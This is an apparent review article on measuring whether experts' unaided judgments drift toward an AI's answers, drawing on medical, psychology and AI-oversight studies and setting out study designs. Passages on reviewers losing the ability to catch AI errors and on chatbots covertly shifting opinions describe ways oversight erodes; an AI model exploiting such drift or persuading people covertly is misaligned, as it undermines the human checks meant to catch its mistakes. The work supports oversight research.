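# Measuring whether expert reviewers' unaided judgments drift toward AI over time

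## What drift toward AI means and what else can look like it

Many experts now work with an AI system. Doctors examine patients with software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, programmers review code that a model has already commented on, and raters judge one AI's output with help from another. The experts usually make the final decision, and their employers count on them to catch the AI's errors. Drift toward AI is a change over time in which the judgments experts make without the AI move closer to the AI's answers. To measure it, researchers compare people's solo work at several dates with AI answers that those people have not seen. The subject is young and draws on medicine, experimental psychology and the study of AI oversight, meaning the checking of AI systems by people or by other systems. The science writer Tim Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's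 influence*, knew of no study that had followed scientists who use AI in their own field and looked for shifts they had not noticed.

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. Doctors used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before it arrived with those they did without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warned that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long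 the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists season and general trends over time as other possible explanations for the drop.

Even taken at face value, the Polish result measures the doctors' skill, not their agreement with the AI. The doctors moved away from the software if they began missing adenomas it would have marked, and toward it if they began missing adenomas it also misses. A detection rate cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires running the software on the same examinations, with its output hidden from the doctors, and comparing the results patient by patient.

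### Why a human check needs its own errors

A second reader adds protection only to the extent that they err on different cases from the first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a worked example in which a hospital audits 1,000 cases and finds that its doctors err on 95 and a language model errs on 75. If the errors were independent, they would overlap on about 7 cases, and the doctors would be right on the other 68 of the model's 75 errors. In the example they overlap on 15, so the doctors are right on 60. If the doctors' 95 errors included all 75 of the model's, the doctors would catch none of them. Their accuracy would be the same in each case, so an employer who tracked only accuracy would miss the difference.

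Some overlap in judgments exists before anyone has used an AI. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. He treats independence as a property of a pair, so a reviewer may be independent of one model but not another. In his view, that independence declines as the reviewer is exposed to the model's output.

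Reviewers who drift toward AI may stop catching mistakes that AI makes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions of the kind that AI oversight involves, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or a model is deceiving its user. Committees of three unaided people were right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model wrong, on 12.7% of the questions. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other. A second AI is therefore a weaker substitute for a person than it may seem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, so the substitute may also be getting weaker.

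Shi and colleagues also gave raters AI help. In one version, Google's Gemini broke the task into parts and suggested answers. The committees' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself. The researchers do not claim that the help caused the change, and these raters could see the suggestions. But drift could produce the same pattern in reviewers who see no suggestions, and then neither they nor a supervisor could notice any deference.

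### Four terms

An unaided judgment is one that a reviewer makes on a case without AI help and without having seen the AI's answer to it. The reviewer may still have seen the AI's answers to thousands of other cases, and the goal is to find out whether those answers have influenced the judgment.

Exposure is the amount and kind of AI output a reviewer has worked with before the measurement. Two doctors who have handled the same number of cases have had different exposure if one saw the AI's verdict after committing to her own and the other started from the AI's draft. Exposure need not involve advice. In one experiment in Glickman and Sharot's (2024) *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them White men, and afterwards more often picked White men as the most likely financial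 managers. Researchers have mostly neglected exposure. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found only 51 that dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated exposure to the algorithm.

Reliance means following AI advice that the reviewer can see. It can be sensible, since the advice is often good. Excessive reliance is called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

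Drift toward AI requires reviewers' judgments to move closer to the AI's over time. A panel that agrees with an AI on nine cases in ten has not drifted if it agreed as often last year and before the AI arrived. The AI must also stay the same. If its developer updates it and the new version happens to answer more as the panel does, agreement rises even though the reviewers' judgments haven't changed. Amoei and colleagues use the similar phrase "complementarity drift" for any loss of the difference between human and machine errors, including losses caused by a change in the model. Here, "drift" means only a change in the reviewers' judgments, whatever its cause, which can be investigated after the drift is observed.

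### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People often take an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others: whether reviewers follow the AI's advice when they can see it, whether they judge like the AI when it is absent, and whether their judgments are becoming more alike.

Glickman and Sharot separated reliance from a shift in unaided judgment in one experiment. Participants saw a group of twelve faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI that leaned toward "sad" and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched about a third of the time, which is reliance. The researchers were more interested in the first answer, which participants gave before seeing the AI's answer for that group. Before they had seen any of the AI's answers, participants called 49.9% of the groups sad,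 and half of the groups really were. By the last block of trials with the AI, they called 61.4% of the groups sad in their first answers.

People can also rely on AI without any lasting shift in their unaided judgment. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after the use of detection software. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations at the start and 39.5% with the software on. After the software was removed, the researchers found no significant change from the start, adjusting for differences between patients. They measured detection, so the doctors' agreement with the software could still have changed. Judgment can also shift without reliance. Requarth points out that a scientist can reject every suggestion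 an AI makes about a grant proposal and still come away thinking about different questions, because spotting a bad suggestion and noticing a change in one's own framing are different abilities.

A finding about displayed advice does not carry over to unaided judgment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback on their answers found an AI adviser that had been wrong every time as persuasive as one that had always been right. This result is about reliance on advice and does not show what the same people would have answered alone a week later.

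Reviewers drift toward AI when their unaided judgments move closer to the AI's, which doesn't always make them more like each other. If reviewers start on different sides of the AI's position and all move toward it, they also move toward each other. But if they start in a cluster and shift together, they get closer to the AI without becoming more alike. Reviewers at two hospitals with different AI systems could even become less alike as each group drifts toward its own system. Reviewers can also become more alike without using AI, for example when a strict new department head makes a whole panel's judgments uniform.

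The evidence on likeness comes mostly from writing and creative work. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews a large body of it, but much of that evidence concerns text that models wrote or helped to write, not unaided work. A few experiments tested people after they had stopped using a model. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had received thinking strategies from a language model still produced less varied sets of ideas without it. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), the gain in creativity disappeared once people no longer had the tool, but their ideas remained more alike. Neither result establishes that people's ideas came closer to the model's.

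### Four explanations of rising agreement

If a panel's unaided judgments match those of an unchanged AI more often this year than last, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

The AI may have influenced the reviewers. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had volunteers classify invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether they had more dark or light cells. Some volunteers received advice from a fictitious AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. When the advice stopped, they kept making the same errors on their own. Influence is the natural explanation because the rule was simple, the right answer was visible, and nothing else in the task pointed toward that mistake. It is much less certain how far this applies to specialists with decades of practice.

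Reviewers and the model may also agree because they learned from the same texts and labels. Glickman and Sharot trained their sad-leaning AI on the answers of 50 people who leaned slightly that way themselves, calling 53% of the groups of faces sad. The AI called 65% of them sad, so it shared their lean even though they had never used it. Amoei and colleagues note that medical models may pick up doctors' habits the same way, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar errors in people's and language models' everyday reasoning. Shared training explains agreement that was always high more easily than agreement that rises. If the model is fixed, agreement can rise only if the reviewers change, for instance when trainees study the same atlas of labelled images that the developers used to build the model.

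A third possibility is common evidence, where the same new facts reach both the reviewers and the AI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the answers that language models later gave, which looks like influence. But the forecasts also moved toward what eventually happened, and once Spiro adjusted for that, there was no clear movement toward the models. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In a hospital, a new guideline could produce the same pattern if the model's developers had it from the start and the doctors read it later.

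Reviewers may come to agree with an AI more often because their own judgment has improved. If the AI is right most of the time, a doctor who becomes more accurate by checking her diagnoses against laboratory results will tend to agree with it more, even if she has never used it. Rising agreement is then a good sign, and a programme that treated every increase as contamination would penalise the reviewers who had improved most.

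Learning from the AI counts as both influence and genuine learning. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was moving right before seeing an algorithm's estimate. Working with an accurate algorithm cut the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with one that exaggerated the rightward share raised their estimates of that share. A real AI is mostly right and sometimes wrong, so a reviewer who learns from it may well become more accurate overall but worse at catching its mistakes, which are the cases that matter most for a human check.

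Asking the reviewers will not settle which explanation holds. Participants in the dots experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. Researchers need to measure drift instead. They first choose the cases and store the AI's answers where the reviewers can't see them. Next they score agreement, correcting for the matches that chance and accuracy alone would produce. They then allow for noise, since a reviewer who meets the same case twice will sometimes contradict herself with no AI involved, and compare reviewers who have had different exposure to AI. Trying to separate the causes is worthwhile only after these steps. One way to do so is to give the AI a randomly chosen preference and check whether it appears in the reviewers' own work.

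## What experiments have found when the AI is taken away

The best guide so far to how large drift might be is a handful of experiments in which people worked with an AI, lost access to it and then judged further cases alone. In some, people kept making the AI's mistakes, and in others they became more skilled. Most of the experiments were short, and their participants were students, trainees or online volunteers.

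### An error that outlasts the AI

The clearest case of people keeping an AI's mistake comes from Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, in which people judged whether dark or light cells were more common. Each sample had 2,500 cells in one of six mixtures, from 80% dark to 80% light. The AI mislabelled only the "40/60" samples, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light, and it mislabelled all of them. These samples were harder than most, but people without AI advice misjudged only 5% to 7% of them. So if people who have worked with the AI get many of these samples wrong and nearly all the others right, the error almost certainly came from the AI.

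In one experiment, 199 online volunteers judged 60 samples, and about half of the volunteers saw the AI's label above each picture. Everyone then judged 25 more samples with no labels. On these, the volunteers who had worked with the AI misjudged 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% for those who had never had it. The gap is about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ.

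The effect was larger in the next experiment, where 98 volunteers judged 40 samples with the AI and then 40 without it. They misjudged 37% of the 40/60 samples while the AI's labels were shown and 33% after the labels were removed, a drop that could be due to chance. Another 99 volunteers worked in the opposite order and misjudged only 7% before they saw the labels. Their error rate also rose to 37% when the labels appeared, so the early practice did not protect them as Vicente and Matute had expected. About four in five participants in this experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

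Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may need time to start looking carefully again after letting the AI do the work, or they may have learned the AI's rule. Another result from the unaided phase supports the second explanation. Some samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer, and the AI had never labelled them. In the first of the two experiments, people who had worked with the AI sorted 58% of these samples in the direction of its error, compared with 43% in the comparison group. In the other experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%. Inattention alone would give people little reason to lean that way.

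How these errors were spread matters to a planner as much as how many there were. Both groups made almost no mistakes on the other mixtures, so the 13-point gap between 18% and 5% shrinks to about three points when averaged over all the unaided samples that had a right answer. The errors were also spread unevenly among the volunteers. The standard deviation was 31 points around the 18% average, so a minority of people must have made most of the errors. A panel's average could therefore look acceptable even if two or three members had drifted substantially.

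### Whether a warning helps

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the task to test whether a warning at the start would reduce the errors people carry into unaided work. In one experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. In another, half of the online volunteers read a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The AI was always wrong on some samples, and the table gives the share of those samples that each group misjudged.

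| Experiment | Group | First phase | Unaided second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, 199 volunteers | Had the AI | 35% | 18% |
| | Never had the AI | 6% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, 98 volunteers | Had the AI | 37% | 33% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, 175 students | Had the AI, read nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | Had the AI, read "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | Had the AI, read "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
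| Vicente and Matute, 2026, 198 volunteers | Had the AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| | Had the AI, general warning | 17% | 14% |

The general warning roughly halved the errors in the unaided phase. The "20% wrong" message seems to have reduced them at least as much, but with so few students the differences in this phase could be due to chance. In a further experiment with 243 volunteers, warnings gave only partial protection. Even with a warning, people who had worked with the AI made more errors than a group that never had it. The researchers found no sign that warnings changed how people sorted the ambiguous half-and-half samples.

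Knowing roughly how often the AI erred did not stop students from copying it either. The group that had read nothing about its accuracy copied it most, even though they guessed afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. Researchers comparing two panels should therefore record what each panel heard about the AI before using it, since that alone could produce a difference in drift.

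### First estimates that move toward the AI's advice

The tissue experiments compare people at one sitting. A series of studies on corporate credit ratings comes closer to measuring drift, because participants repeatedly gave their own estimates over weeks, each time before seeing the AI's. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, ran six such studies of three sessions each and found that people's first estimates became more similar to the AI's advice over time.

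*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier conference paper, reports two experiments of this kind, one with 122 business students in South Korea and the other with 135. The students rated 30 companies on a 20-step scale, ten per session, over about two months. After each estimate, they saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. In the experiment with 135 students, they also saw the company's rating from the previous year before making their first estimate.

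The researchers measured the gap between each first estimate and the AI's rating. With each company, the gap shrank by about 0.04 of a step for students who had no previous rating to use and grew by about 0.08 for students who could see one. The researchers concluded that people come to resemble the AI unless they have other information to rely on.

That conclusion depends on how the statistical model divides up the change. The model has a term for the effect of each additional company and separate terms for the sessions, which are large and negative in the experiment with the previous rating. If the session terms compare the second and third sessions with the first, and the count of companies runs from 1 to 30, the model implies that the average gap narrowed between the first and third sessions in both experiments, by about one step without the previous rating and about two steps with it.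 These changes are substantial, since the AI's own typical error was about 2.5 steps.

The cause of the students' movement toward the AI is harder to establish. They saw a summary of their performance after each session, and their accuracy rose. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, that improvement alone could have brought them closer to it. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies, links the change to feedback on how accurate people and the AI had been. Everyone in the two conference experiments received AI advice, so no group had the feedback alone.

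Measuring drift also requires a fixed AI, but about half of the students worked with a version that took their first estimates into account in its advice. With that version, the gap could narrow because the AI's advice moved toward the student's estimates.

Most first estimates came soon after the student had seen the AI's rating of another company. Only the opening estimates of the second and third sessions followed a break of several days, so those few would be the best evidence of whether the AI's influence lasts.

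### Gains in skill

People can also be better at a job after using an AI. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments at a teaching hospital in China with 576 medical trainees who were new to diagnosing from scans. After a lecture and a short workshop, the trainees judged whether the nodules on 30 lung CT scans were benign or malignant. The correct answers came from tissue examined after surgery or from three years of follow-up.

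In the second experiment, 80 of the 240 trainees had AI help with the first 15 of their 30 scans. The AI outlined the nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed features such as size and composition. These trainees then judged the other 15 scans alone and got 87.7% right. A group that had never had the AI got 77.8% right, so the earlier help raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points.

This AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly, which made it about as accurate as the fictitious AI in the tissue experiments, which was right on 50 of 60 samples. Accuracy therefore can't explain why people kept the tissue AI's errors but gained lasting skill from this one. A likelier explanation is that the two groups started with different abilities. The tissue volunteers could already see which colour was more common, so the only new thing they could learn from the AI was its mistake. The trainees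 were still learning what a malignant nodule looks like, and the AI gave them mostly correct examples. The tissue AI's errors were also all on one recognisable type of sample, which made them easy to learn as a rule. Experienced reviewers are probably more like the tissue volunteers than the trainees, because they already do the task well and have less to gain.

The 9.9-point gain doesn't rule out the possibility that trainees inherited errors from the AI. He and colleagues counted the errors that trainees shared with one another, not those they shared with the AI. The AI also made only five errors in the whole set of scans, so there would be few cases in which to look for copying.

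For each scan that a trainee got wrong in the unaided part, He and colleagues also counted how many others in the same group had got it wrong. The average was about 32 in the group that never had the AI and 18 in the group that had used it on earlier scans. They take the lower figure as a sign that trainees kept their own ways of reading scans, but people who make fewer errors will share fewer by chance alone. If the errors had fallen at random, the averages would have been roughly 18 and 10, so the overlap was a little under twice the chance level in both groups. By this rough calculation, the AI made trainees more accurate without making their errors noticeably more or less alike.

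The result was less favourable when trainees saw the AI only in the workshop, where they watched an instructor go through ten cases with its output on screen. They got 82.4% of the later scans right, still better than those who never saw the AI, but their errors overlapped at about 2.1 times the chance level. The researchers calculated that errors on the same scans would lower the accuracy of a three-person majority vote by 5.8 percentage points in this group, 5.2 in the group without AI and 2.6 among those who had used it on earlier scans. They suggest that comparing the AI's answer with one's own attempt helps people form their own way of judging, while watching annotated examples gives everyone a similar one.

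He and colleagues also review experiments in which unaided work got worse. Students who had received full solutions to mathematics problems from a GPT model did worse once they lost access to it. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library later understood it less well, especially if they had left the writing or debugging to the AI. In those tasks, people could take the AI's answer without working through the problem themselves. The trainees reading lung scans still had the scan in front of them and had to commit to a diagnosis, with a cash prize for the best performers. Reviewers who edit an AI's draft may be more like the students, while those who read the case with the AI's verdict beside it may be more like the trainees.

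### How long the effects last

In the tissue and lung-scan experiments, participants worked unaided immediately after working with the AI. The online volunteers in the 2026 tissue experiments finished the whole task in about 15 minutes. For effects over weeks or months, a planner has to turn to research on opinions, which is an imperfect substitute because opinions on public questions have no right answer to check against.

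Some of this research, like the study of drift, concerns influence that people don't notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted. In March 2026, Mor Naaman of Cornell, who had worked on that experiment, and other researchers published two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. According to their summary, carried in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the assistant's autocomplete suggestions leaned to one side of issues such as the death penalty, and people's opinions moved the same way. The shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to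 Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

Williams-Ceci, one of the researchers, reports in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. If so, how often reviewers accept an AI's advice is a poor measure of how much it has influenced them. Naaman told Scientific American that warnings made no difference, whether they came before or after the writing. Warnings did make a difference in the tissue experiments, perhaps because a wary participant could check the AI's label against the cells, while someone writing about the death penalty has nothing comparable to check a suggestion against.

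In one of the autocomplete experiments, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, waited several weeks, and then had them write with the assistant and answer the final survey. The wait kept each person's baseline separate from the writing task, but because it came before the task, the experiment doesn't show how long the shift in opinion lasted.

Other studies measured people's views again weeks or months later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a conversation, most often toward the end of that range. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage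 points to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot's effect on moral judgments was about 0.4 standard deviations two weeks later. But the follow-up had only about 45 people, and the result was barely statistically significant after the researchers removed two outliers.

If drift faded as political opinions do, a shift of half a standard deviation straight after AI use would shrink to about 0.2 standard deviations a month later. Reviewers tested after two weeks' leave may therefore show much less drift than the same reviewers tested at the end of a working day with the AI. But most of the people in those political studies had a single conversation, while reviewers see the AI's answers every day, which could renew the effect before it fades.

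Evidence on repeated exposure is scarce, and the largest experiment found very little effect. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. An ordinary panel of reviewers is too small to detect a shift of 0.034. But participants encountered the chatbot's arguments only when a conversation turned to the policy, whereas a reviewer may see the AI's verdicts on the same type of case dozens of times a day. Participants also began with a view that the chatbot opposed, while a reviewer facing a borderline scan may have no firm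 view.

### From volunteers to specialists

None of these experiments measured whether experienced specialists' solo judgments moved toward an AI's. The volunteers in the tissue study were lay people and students. The students in the credit-rating experiments knew something about business, and Lee and colleagues found broadly similar results with full-time employees, but they did not specifically test professional credit analysts. The participants in the study by He and colleagues were at the start of their medical training, and the researchers caution that experts may respond differently.

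The research on specialists addresses related questions. The Polish colonoscopy study measured how often experienced doctors found growths. *Feels like thinking* (Requarth, 2026) describes an Anthropic trial that gave trained analysts an AI with randomly assigned preferences, but the trial looked at choices they made while working with the AI. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after they had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the criteria behind the predictions. This is the closest match to drift among experts, but we can't estimate the typical size of the drift from a case study of one group.

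Specialists might drift less than the tissue volunteers because they have years of experience to draw on, or more because they spend months with the AI instead of minutes. No one can yet tell which effect is stronger, so it is risky to base a study on a shift of half a standard deviation. Researchers would do better to plan for a shift of perhaps 0.2 standard deviations, the size that might remain after a month, and to look for it in the cases the AI gets wrong.

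## Choosing the cases and recording AI answers out of sight

A drift study needs two sets of answers to the same cases, one from the AI and one from reviewers who have not seen the AI's. Researchers choose the cases and store the AI's answers before they bring in the reviewers. Mistakes at this stage can look like drift, because easier cases or an updated AI can also raise agreement.

### Choosing the cases

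Researchers should start with a random sample of the reviewers' recent work, which shows how often people and the AI agree in ordinary conditions. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, 100 random cases include only about ten AI errors, so two or three unusual cases could change the result. Researchers therefore add cases they already know the AI gets wrong. They can find these by running the AI on a large archive of cases with confirmed answers, such as scans followed by a tissue test.

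Researchers should mix the added cases in with the others for reviewers to judge, but report the two groups separately. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for studies of AI judges, models that grade another AI's work. A set in which the AI is wrong half the time is good for finding drift but misleading about everyday agreement.

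The people who decide the correct answer for each case must not see the AI's answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Experts who saw such suggestions while deciding the correct answers might accept some of the AI's errors as correct. Those cases would then be missing from the most important group, the cases the AI got wrong. Using a tissue test or long follow-up to establish the correct answer avoids this problem.

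Some cases should have no settled answer. In an audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of 124 consultations but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Reviewers can't become more accurate on a question like that, so better accuracy can't explain a move toward the AI. To find such cases, researchers ask several experts to judge independently, then record any disagreement instead of forcing a verdict. A scan that experts disagree about doesn't qualify if a tissue test can show who was right.

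Reviewers also must not have seen the AI's answer to any test case during their daily work. The safest sources of cases are another hospital or an archive from before the AI was in use.

### Repeating some cases and replacing others

An anchor case is one that the same reviewer judges again later. The case hasn't changed, so a different answer must come from the reviewer, although people also contradict themselves with no AI involved. The main weakness of anchor cases is that reviewers may remember them. A radiologist who remembers her earlier answer may repeat it, which would hide drift. She may also have heard how the patient fared, and her new answer would then reflect the outcome. Researchers can reduce both problems by avoiding striking cases, giving no feedback between sessions and asking reviewers afterwards which cases they recognised.

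Fresh cases prevent reviewers from relying on their memory of earlier ones. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a way to test what people can do alone after using AI to check factual claims. The later test would use only new claims, checked to make sure none paraphrases an earlier one. Because one batch of new claims may be harder than another, Trattner proposes rotating matched lists between participants.

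Suppose reviewers who have not drifted would match the AI on 75% of list A and 85% of list B. If everyone judges A this year and B next year, agreement rises by ten points even though no one's judgment has changed. If half the reviewers take the lists in the opposite order, their agreement falls by ten points and the two changes cancel. A real drift of four points toward the AI would then show up as a rise of 14 points in one half and a fall of 6 in the other, for an average rise of four.

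A study should use both anchor cases and fresh cases. Anchors give a cleaner comparison of one reviewer's judgments over time, and fresh cases show whether a result holds when reviewers can't rely on memory. The reference answers for anchors can become outdated, however. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses cases labelled by people to tell whether an AI system or its AI judge has changed, and this method relies on the labels remaining valid. If a new guideline changes what counts as a correct diagnosis, researchers need to update the reference answers and rescore the earlier judgments against them.

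### Recording the AI's answers

Silent recording, also called shadow mode in medicine, means running the AI on a case and storing its answer without showing it to the reviewer. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a system that runs alongside normal care while its outputs stay out of the medical record. Keeping them out also matters when measuring drift, because a reviewer could otherwise come across the AI's answer while reading a patient's notes.

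In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, software generated suggestions in the background even when physicians worked without AI help. Three assessors then scored the physicians' diagnoses and the AI's without knowing whether the physician had seen the suggestions. Drift studies need similar blinding whenever reviewers answer in their own words. An assessor has to decide whether "chest infection" matches "bronchitis", and knowing that the reviewer had used AI for a year could sway that decision.

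It is best to run the AI on every case before the first session, including cases that reviewers won't see for another year or two, so that the study can continue even if the developer withdraws the model. Researchers can store the cases for as long as they like, because a fresh case only has to be new to the reviewer. However, the later lists won't reflect the newest patients, so researchers may want to add a small batch of recent cases at each date while the model is still available.

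Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may call a nodule benign in one run and malignant in the next. Because a single answer would depend partly on chance, researchers can run the model perhaps 25 times on each case, starting afresh each time, and record the most common answer (the modal answer) as the AI's.

Researchers should keep all 25 answers to each case, because the spread shows how closely anyone could be expected to match the model. If 20 of the 25 runs return "malignant", a single run matches the most common answer 80% of the time. The average of this figure over all the cases is the model's agreement with itself, and it serves as a practical ceiling for reviewers. If the average is 80%, a reviewer who matches the most common answer in 78% of cases does so almost as often as a single run of the model. The ceiling isn't a strict limit, because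 a reviewer could exceed it by always choosing the most common answer. Cases on which the runs split almost evenly have no clear AI answer and don't belong among the known errors.

### A silent trial at a children's hospital

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed in patients with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The condition goes away without treatment in some infants, while others need surgery. From August to December 2020, clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions without showing them to the clinicians. The researchers later collected the clinicians' decisions about surgery. A drift study could use the same arrangement, repeated at several dates.

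The paper reports no change in clinicians' decisions after they saw predictions, and the trial was not designed to look for one. The change that Vicente and Matute attribute to Kwong and colleagues matches a later case study in NEJM AI, also with Kwong as first author. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, that study concerned one nurse practitioner, Mandy Rickard, who led the hydronephrosis clinic and oversaw the model. During the model's silent trial, she found she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

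The research team attributes the change to her repeated exposure to the model. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one person with no comparison group, and her patients or her experience could have changed over the three years. The share of children sent for scans also doesn't measure agreement with the model.

The case is more useful as a warning that blinding can fail. The 2022 paper describes the clinical team as blinded, yet one clinician learned the model's habits during a silent trial, probably because she was also overseeing the model. The researchers suggest limiting how much clinicians can be influenced, especially where one person provides most of the care. They also believe that collecting and labelling the data can shape a clinician's intuition. People who run the AI, prepare its data or read its stored answers should therefore not serve as reviewers in a drift study.

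The 2022 trial also shows how a technical detail can change agreement. On a test set of older images, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it ranks every obstructed kidney above every healthy one and 0.5 is chance. On the new patients it scored 0.50 and classed all 523 kidney images as obstructed. Much of the drop came from the change in file format from JPEG for the older images to PNG for the new ones. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.84.

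By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the model's verdicts matched the eventual decision on surgery for 26% of the images before this fix and 45% after it. The clinicians' decisions were the same in both calculations. A drift study that changed its image format between its first and second years could have reported a 19-point rise in agreement even if the reviewers' judgments had not changed.

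Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on the old and new data combined. They had labelled a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, and they note that this label partly reflects surgeons' judgment. So the retrained model had learned from the clinicians' recent decisions, and any increase in agreement could have come from the AI's answers moving toward the clinicians' judgments.

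### Keeping the reference model fixed

Researchers compare every set of judgments with one fixed version of the AI, the reference model, so that changes in the AI aren't mistaken for changes in the reviewers. Wang and Baiocchi similarly assume in their trial designs that nobody retrains or updates the algorithm during the trial. The natural choice of reference model is the version reviewers have worked with, since they would drift toward that one.

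Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a developer's update creates a new version even if the product name stays the same. They recommend keeping everything that affects the output constant, including the prompt, the preparation of the inputs and any tools the model uses. In one audit they cite, changing only the instructions to an AI judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Trattner also recommends archiving any documents the AI retrieves. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 35 of 131 studies of AI for eye images reported the model version.

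Some updates change a model much more than others. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with a 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on one test from 46% to 62% (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). Successive releases of another model, MiniMax, differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Releases with similar or even equal accuracy still aren't interchangeable in a drift study, because they can make different mistakes.

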